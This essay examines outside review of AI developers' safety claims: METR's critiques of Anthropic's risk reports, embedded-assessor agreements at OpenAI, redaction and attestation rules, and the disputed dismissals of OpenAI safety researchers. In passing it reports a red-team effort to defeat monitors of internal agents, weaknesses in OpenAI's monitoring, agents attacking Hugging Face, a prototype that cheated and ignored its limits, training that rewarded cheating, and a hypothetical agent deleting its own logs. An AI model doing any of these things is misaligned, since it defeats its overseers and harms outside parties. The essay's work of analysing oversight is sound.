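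The policy's timing may limit a reviewer's influence. Anthropic need not send the report to outside reviewers until a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, by which time the chief executive has approved it. The company says it will try to have outside reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 were voluntary, because Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate even entry-level AI research. The current rules for compulsory reviews are better in some respects than the terms of METR's May review:

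| | Rule for compulsory reviews, July 2026 | METR's review of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least one outside reviewer receives each section | METR reviewed the section on automated research, but not the two on chemical and biological weapons |
| Time | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days | METR published nine weeks after it began |
| Publication | Reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential | Anthropic could veto the whole review, but did not |

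### A claim about sixteen employees

METR began publishing two versions of each review in March 2026, when it assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February version of the report and a revised draft it received on 3 March, and listed the differences between its two reviews, which makes it easier to see what a review changed. METR again had access to non-public material, in this case five redacted passages, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

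METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on 8 May, examines Anthropic's claim in its February risk report that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees that also appears in the system card. Anthropic summarised the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

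In the survey, the 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five did not at first choose "unlikely", the lowest available answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

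In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the summary was therefore inaccurate, and proposed saying that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction and removed the objection from the updated version of its review. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version, which still contains the objection.

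The error favoured Anthropic, as one would expect if concern for its reputation had shaped the summary. But careless summarising seems more likely than an attempt to hide a dissenter, because the company had already disclosed the five initial answers in its system card and it gave METR the information that exposed the mistake.

Correcting the sentence did little to strengthen the argument, because the survey had a more serious flaw. "Unlikely" covered every probability below 50%, so fifteen employees who thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who thought it was zero. Anthropic had also told employees that the survey was a main input to a decision on whether to rule out a higher risk level, labelled the key table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see", and followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think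 that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, but METR had received only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic would need a new survey to fix these problems.

METR wrote that, with only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research.

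Most of that second kind of evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The survey had asked about the next three months, and roughly three months had passed by the time METR published its review. METR could therefore tell the public that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but too late to improve the decision to release Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

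### What review can and cannot change

In both the pilot and the May review, METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but criticized the case for it. The pilot review led Anthropic to correct a fact about its training. The May review led METR to expect more accurate wording, and in it METR told the public that the published evidence was inadequate. A reader who trusts METR should therefore give Anthropic's survey less weight without trusting Anthropic's conclusion any less.

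Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but for other reasons. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company changed the estimate from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, and argued that it should at least do so next time. The May review is the latest review of an Anthropic risk report listed in METR's *Featured Research*.

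A critic could object that an outsider who reviews a finished report assesses evidence its author chose. Anthropic decided to survey its staff, wrote the questions and selected what to report. METR could show that the survey was weak, but a reviewer can easily overlook evidence the author never mentions. One defence is that reviewers may ask for more evidence and publish their disagreements. METR did both, and found the errors about training pressure and the missing answer only because it asked.

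This defence works best when the reviewer knows what to ask. The August report described a problem that outsiders might never have thought of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people could access. A reviewer of the February report could have asked whether any traffic bypassed the filters. But if Anthropic had not yet noticed the gap, its staff might have answered no in good faith, and only someone able to inspect the systems would have found it. METR's assumptions for the pilot included a broad one, that Anthropic had withheld no other essential information about the model's dangerous abilities. This assumption helps against deliberate omissions by an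 honest company, but not against ignorance or lying.

A reviewer also needs permission to publish its disagreements. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, and METR wants future agreements to allow the company only to redact sensitive information. Anthropic weakened this veto by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, readers would have known about it and could have drawn their own conclusions.

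### When the outsider writes the report

In May 2026 METR also published its own risk report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, adds that METR examined information about the models' capabilities, alignment and control measures. METR also prepared a private report on each company.

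METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. At about the same time, Anthropic reported that the risk from misalignment was very low. Both conclusions can be true, because agents might start such a deployment and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But METR's conclusion leaves readers with a different impression, one that is much less comfortable for a developer.

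METR calls its report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, which is plausible, though METR is praising its own work. Because METR wrote the report itself, it could choose the question and compare several companies, which a reviewer of a single developer's report cannot do. METR still needed each company to agree to take part and supply models and internal information, so a company that disliked the result could refuse next time.

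## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

A reviewer who works from a finished report has to guess what the company left out. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, dates a matching pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to 12 September.

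An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works on a developer's premises with access to internal material. Employee-like access, taken literally, is a demanding standard. An employee who wonders whether the safety filters cover every route into a model can search the code, read what colleagues wrote when they built the filters, and ask a coworker. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in the summer, however, had to request each dataset.

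### Two early trials

Both companies had already let outsiders in for short periods. In an exercise that METR (2026) described in March, one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff, so not all of the researcher's colleagues could read the full findings. METR said publicly, however, that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Readers could therefore learn how the private findings affected a published argument without seeing confidential details. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) later used evidence from an embedded exercise, evidently this one.

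OpenAI's trial ran from 21 July, the day the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, to 11 August. It overlapped with the investigation of the attack but was separate from it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misaligned behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

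METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so the current system may be better or worse than what they found.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was released to the public on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it redacted. In this respect the terms were worse than those of the Hugging Face investigation, whose authors could tell readers whether the missing material mattered. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the reviewers said they had not intended the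 pilot to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring.

Security justifies much of this. A description of how to evade a monitor is useful to an attacker, and conceivably to a later model trained on it. But security doesn't explain why the reviewers had no right to state how many redactions OpenAI made, or whether any of them affected a conclusion, since that information would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI agreed to better terms for the Hugging Face investigation during the same weeks, so the most likely explanation is that nobody thought hard about publication when planning a technical exercise. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

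### What each side wanted

The pledges left almost everything to negotiation. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers usually give software makers time to do the same. The delay also affects the company's reputation, because the public first hears of a weakness together with the news that the company has dealt with it, as happened with the monitoring pilot.

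In mid-October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* attributes this to the companies' concern that findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier dealings said the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and necessary for judging a model's risks. The companies also feared that evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals.

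These are reasonable fears. In August, METR disclosed in a post listed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a developer that lets six outsiders see its training code is relying on their employer's security as well as their discretion.

On 14 October METR made its own demands that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish in good time, and be open about redactions and the limits of access. The same month, a METR proposal for assessing alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend) described a broad survey of how a developer's agents misbehave and what the worst plausible results might be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's standard for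 access, which is that independent experimenters should ideally have the code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

Letting an assessor survey all of a developer's training runs matters as much as giving access to individual runs, because the assessor can then choose which to investigate. A developer that chooses one run for inspection may pick a good one, or one whose problems it already knows.

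### The agreements

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal computations instead of its outputs.

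Transluce set out its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, is nearly as informative. OpenAI also wrote common protocols for its assessors, covering disputes, conversations with employees, attestation, conflicts of interest and publication, among other things. In the table, "common protocol" refers to these protocols, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

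| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | — | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December | — | — |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
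| Material seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to the agreed claims | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
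| Staff who may be interviewed | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | — | — |
| Payment | None | — | None; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks | None | — |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Common protocol | Common protocol |
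| Attestation | — | Needed to publish what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Common protocol | Common protocol | Common protocol |
| Disputes | METR may question redactions in public | Common protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee, which Transluce may also approach directly | Common protocol | Common protocol |
| Conflicts and cooling-off | Evaluators may not hold shares in the developer or take its funding | Disclosure of conflicts; cooling-off periods | The same, and OpenAI screens the staff | Disclosure of conflicts; cooling-off periods | Disclosure of conflicts; cooling-off periods |
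| Right to publish limits | May describe and dispute redactions without revealing their content | May explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Will publish its requests for access and OpenAI's answers | — | — |

A cooling-off period for people who move between an assessor and a developer could ease OpenAI's fear about rivals. It could also help readers, since an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI soon has a reason to judge it favorably.

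METR can afford its usual policy of taking no payment because by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports the rule at Anthropic against shares and funding.

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the five for an assessor. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings, a right it had held over the review METR published in May. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR is also assessing Anthropic's practices, so it can examine what people at the company did as well as what the models did.

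Even these terms leave gaps. Legally privileged information is off limits, and a company can make much of an internal inquiry privileged by running it through its lawyers. Anthropic can also remove details of model architecture, even when they matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read, that would be the most important safety fact about the model. METR could say that Anthropic had removed something about architecture and that METR objected, but not what was removed.

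Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the assessors' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

METR is also the only evaluator with such access, which is the third of three tiers Anthropic is building. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. That chapter probably contains the report's most dangerous details, which is a fair reason for caution. But Anthropic could redact those details, as it does with METR, and requiring permission also lets it block SecureBio's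 opinion of the chapter's argument. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

### An unfavourable fact under Apollo's terms

Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

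Suppose an Apollo assessor is working on the claim about internal use. An OpenAI engineer mentions that a coding agent deleted part of its own activity log in October, and that her team restored the log and told nobody.

If she approaches the assessor and OpenAI has not approved her for such conversations, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would then know who wanted to talk, and she might well drop the matter, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders. The rest of this example assumes that OpenAI has approved her.

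The assessor now knows something that Apollo cannot yet publish. Under its terms, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo asks for an attestation and OpenAI declines.

Apollo's next step is to look for the log. The engineer has told the assessor roughly where to search, which may be the most useful part of the conversation. If the monitoring records show the deletion, Apollo can publish the finding based on them, and OpenAI's refusal no longer matters much. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. If the agent ran on a model outside that agreement, Apollo would have to ask for more access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property as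 grounds on which OpenAI may withhold material.

If Apollo finds no other evidence, it can't publish the deletion. Presumably it can't publish the conclusion that a model attempted subversion either, because that conclusion would rest on the conversation. It can decline to endorse OpenAI's claim, write that OpenAI refused an attestation, and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that something came up about internal use and that OpenAI would not confirm it.

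A single refusal does not justify a strong inference, because an honest company also refuses to attest to false statements. Suppose the assessor thinks the engineer's story has an 80% chance of being true, and OpenAI refuses to attest to all false statements and half of the true ones that would embarrass it. After the refusal, the chance that the story is true is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. The refusal makes the story slightly less likely, even though OpenAI in this example often hides the truth. Readers could learn something only from a pattern. If Apollo were allowed to report that OpenAI had attested to 19 favourable statements and refused all six unfavourable ones, readers could draw their own conclusions.

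The attestation rule serves a decent purpose, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a false story about a named company in a respected report would be hard to retract. But Apollo could guard against such errors itself by looking for a second source or labelling the claim as one person's account. Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the rule well, because OpenAI can already ask Apollo to redact any secret an employee reveals. The rule adds protection against error and embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two OpenAI had in mind.

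In METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, attestations covered facts that METR could not check. Under its own agreement, Apollo already knows the facts but needs the company's signed permission before telling anyone.

### Redaction and unfavourable findings

Apollo's terms also limit the redactions OpenAI may request. It may ask for confidential information to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News reports that the same principle applies to material OpenAI might withhold from Apollo.

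Suppose that Apollo finds the log after all and drafts this sentence: "In four of 50 sessions, an agent switched off the logging tool by exploiting a flaw in its update process." OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the flaw, because an attacker could use it, but not to remove "four of 50" just because the number looks bad. Apollo might then publish that agents switched off a logging tool in four of 50 sessions, by a method that OpenAI had asked it to withhold.

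The word "simply" weakens the rule because it makes the rule depend on the company's motive. Hardly anything an embedded assessor sees is public, so almost every unfavourable fact is also confidential, and a company that objects for both reasons can always cite confidentiality. OpenAI could object to "four of 50" on the ground that the number reveals how much it uses its agents internally, and that might be true.

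Anthropic's rule for METR partly avoids this problem because it is based on categories of information. METR can tell whether a sentence contains customer data by reading it.

Apollo's rule is still useful because it gives an assessor something to cite in a dispute and requires an OpenAI manager who wants to cut a finding to give a reason in writing. Apollo may then tell readers how the redaction affects its conclusions and their ability to assess them. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers the freedom to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement.

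### Models that the public may not hear about

Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that the agreement prevents it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will test at least one such model.

If Transluce had been at OpenAI in June under its current terms, and had found that the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack cheated and ignored its limits, it could have told OpenAI but not the public. This restriction has a commercial justification, since competitors can learn what is coming from results about an unreleased model. But outsiders know least about internal models, and these models can harm people outside the company, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

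The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. This guards against a manager burying a result, but it doesn't help customers or regulators, who will have to trust the committee to act on what it reads.

Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is a good rule for outside reviews generally. The company doesn't have to reveal any secrets, and if it declined nine requests out of ten, readers will know to put less trust in a reassuring conclusion.

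### Does the access match the pledge?

Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." Apollo holds that a truly independent assessment requires employee-level access, including to records a developer might prefer to hide. It called its own pilot an ambitious first step.

The sharpest critics were the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. According to thezvi, who collected their statements, they think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access and scope. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access.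 He says nobody had a good answer. All three have an obvious grievance, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know what an outsider at OpenAI needs.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made more specific complaints in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She called the assessors' scopes very narrow and said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, who help an assessor find blind spots. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, in which the company promises Apollo and Transluce conversations with researchers but mentions none for METR or Goodfire. Von Arx also said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

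The lack of access to Slack may matter more than it sounds. Code and transcripts show what the models did, but evidence of what staff knew and decided is mostly in messages. These can show when staff first noticed a problem, how seriously they took it and who decided to carry on. In the Hugging Face case, the facts that reflected worst on OpenAI were of this kind, such as the advice on 27 June to let a test continue after an alert. None of OpenAI's four agreements appears to cover such decisions. thezvi similarly objects that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check he considers an evaluator's main job.

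Messages also contain personal remarks, legal advice and commercial plans, so a company could have good reasons to keep them from outsiders. But Anthropic gave METR access to internal systems while excluding customer data and legal material, so the problem can evidently be overcome.

Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's control over the assessors. It reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team, chooses which staff they may speak to, and gives each assessor different terms. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not give its subject the final say on so much. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The criticism is accurate for Transluce, whose page confirms that OpenAI must approve its staff. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and critics of OpenAI ought to welcome the screening for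 conflicts.

The magazine also called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings as well. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and added that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Debugging a company's training runs is a service to the company, and it seems odd to count it as an independent assessment, even though a firm that refuses such an offer is presumably not desperate to please OpenAI.

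METR's assessment at OpenAI falls between these cases. Within the selected training run, METR sets its own priorities and can design its own searches and experiments. The run is OpenAI's largest in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. It is a sensible choice because OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack that training had rewarded some cheating. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. A second, broader assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope, which they had not done by 16 November.

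### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish best practices. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

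The lack of settled standards explains why OpenAI had to make choices, but not why it so often chose the narrower option. By November it had METR's month-old proposal and Anthropic's agreement with METR, which showed that a direct competitor could accept broader access. Transluce will document its conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' operating conditions. None of these is a settled norm for the industry.

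The promise to deepen access is more persuasive, because part of it is concrete. OpenAI and Transluce both say they plan a second assessment in early 2027. OpenAI expects it to last about eight weeks and to include more models, deeper access to its alignment tests, and information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would bring an outsider much closer to the decisions critics want examined. Transluce cautions that the two organizations have not settled the details.

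OpenAI also had only nine weeks between Altman's pledge and the announcement, a short time to negotiate with four organisations and build a secure workspace. Anthropic reached its agreement with METR in about half that time, but with just one organisation at the top tier. Lack of time could explain short pilots and a small choice of models. It is a weaker explanation for a rule against publishing results on internal models, since a company in a hurry could have left such a rule out.

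OpenAI's announcement suggests that the company has lowered its ambitions. It presented the assessments as support for OpenAI's commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's pledge. Thezvi still welcomed the agreements, because the partners are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them.

OpenAI's assessors had published no results by 23 November. METR's list of posts up to that date includes the summary of the summer pilot but nothing from the November agreement. Transluce will start in early December, so its six weeks will run into January. Apollo has not announced a starting date.

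METR has published two more reviews of Anthropic's work, both on the August risk report. The first, dated 20 October, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, dated 5 November, covers automated research. The first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR had probably done much of the work before then. A METR publication about an incident or practice that Anthropic had not already written up would be a better test of the agreement.

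## Internal vetting, and staff who talk to outsiders

An assessor looking for an incident that a developer has not written up will usually need an employee's help. Employees know which tests the company ran, which logs it kept and what an earlier draft of a report contained. They also write most of the findings, and colleagues in legal, policy and communications may then decide what happens to those findings.

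Internal vetting leaves little public evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what the company thought appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo spoke under his own name and as a former employee, but he gave a general impression rather than an account of a particular paper being blocked.

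### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025, four unnamed people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. According to WIRED's sources, he told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Cunningham declined to comment.

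WIRED obtained one document, an internal message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world should also build solutions to the problems AI raises. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and widened its economic research, which covers disruption as well as benefits.

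Kwon's message is the firmest evidence, but it contains no instruction to suppress a result. A manager could still use it to hold one back, since a researcher who finds that a product will eliminate jobs may wait a long time for a solution. No withheld paper has become public, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI blocked good research or declined to publish weak research.

OpenAI lists "reputational" risks alongside compliance, security and operational ones when it describes its risk management in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Most large companies would write something similar, and the category alone is little evidence of who can stop a publication.

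### Child-safety research at Meta

The evidence about Meta is better because it includes documents as well as named witnesses. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress internal documents about the company's research on children. By their account, Meta changed its rules for studying sensitive subjects about six weeks after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. It suggested that researchers could involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

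Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified before a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had shaped or suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Sattizahn also described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said his boss had made him delete the recording.

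Meta replied that its critics had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

The privacy rule can justify deleting some recordings, though it is unclear whether it applied to a teenager's remark about his brother. The number of approved studies does not resolve the complaint, which was about what lawyers did to the studies. But the advice to involve lawyers does not prove that Meta wanted to hide harm from the public, because companies facing lawsuits routinely give such advice. Whatever Meta's motive, advice like this could make safety research legally privileged and so keep it from outside reviewers.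 Even METR cannot see legally privileged material at Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and whose work included talking to outsiders. All three had contributed to a 2025 paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The fullest chronology is in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

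In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs in which models write down less of their reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, he gave him a version without company secrets.

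Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating a leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

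About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the statement.

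The two sides disagree on nearly every important point:

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What the public lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The three broke its policies more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | A description of the information and of who received it |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason | They acted within the norms of the time, and talking to METR was Korbak's job | The deleted messages and the exact terms of any permission |
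| An executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI told Wang that she had lost her job for repeatedly accessing the inbox; she says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |
| Motive | A breach of trust | Retaliation for raising safety concerns or working with outsiders | Internal records of the decision |

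No public evidence shows that any of the three leaked anything. In their letter, summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they deny being the source for The Information's article. Greenblatt also denies giving the site confidential information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which is not obviously the same as the design of its models.

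OpenAI has decent reasons not to publish its evidence. Describing a secret to prove that somebody shared it might reveal the secret, and employers generally keep such matters private. But the three say they never received a written explanation either. A private letter telling Korbak what he had sent to whom would have revealed nothing new to him. OpenAI's lawyers may have worried that he would use it in court. That is a reason for caution, but without an explanation he can't answer the charge.

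The case for retaliation is circumstantial. All three had pressed OpenAI on awkward subjects, and Korbak believes he was fired for his warnings about losing visibility into models' reasoning. But an honest leak investigation would also start with the staff who talked most to outsiders, and in an AI company many of those people work on safety. Balesni seems unsure which explanation is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

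The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had proposed.

The disappearing messages made the dispute much harder to settle, because deleted messages can't be used to prove a leak or clear the sender. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and deleting chats does protect them if somebody steals a phone. But if the whole conversation had taken place on OpenAI's Slack, the company would have a record that an independent arbitrator could read.

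### What employees know that a report leaves out

Staff warnings before the Hugging Face attack show why employees' willingness to talk matters for safety documents. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report syndicated in DT Next, describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but it relied on unnamed workers for the claim that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

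OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but these employees had already told senior executives. An internal channel guarantees that somebody receives a warning, but the company may still not act on it or mention it later.

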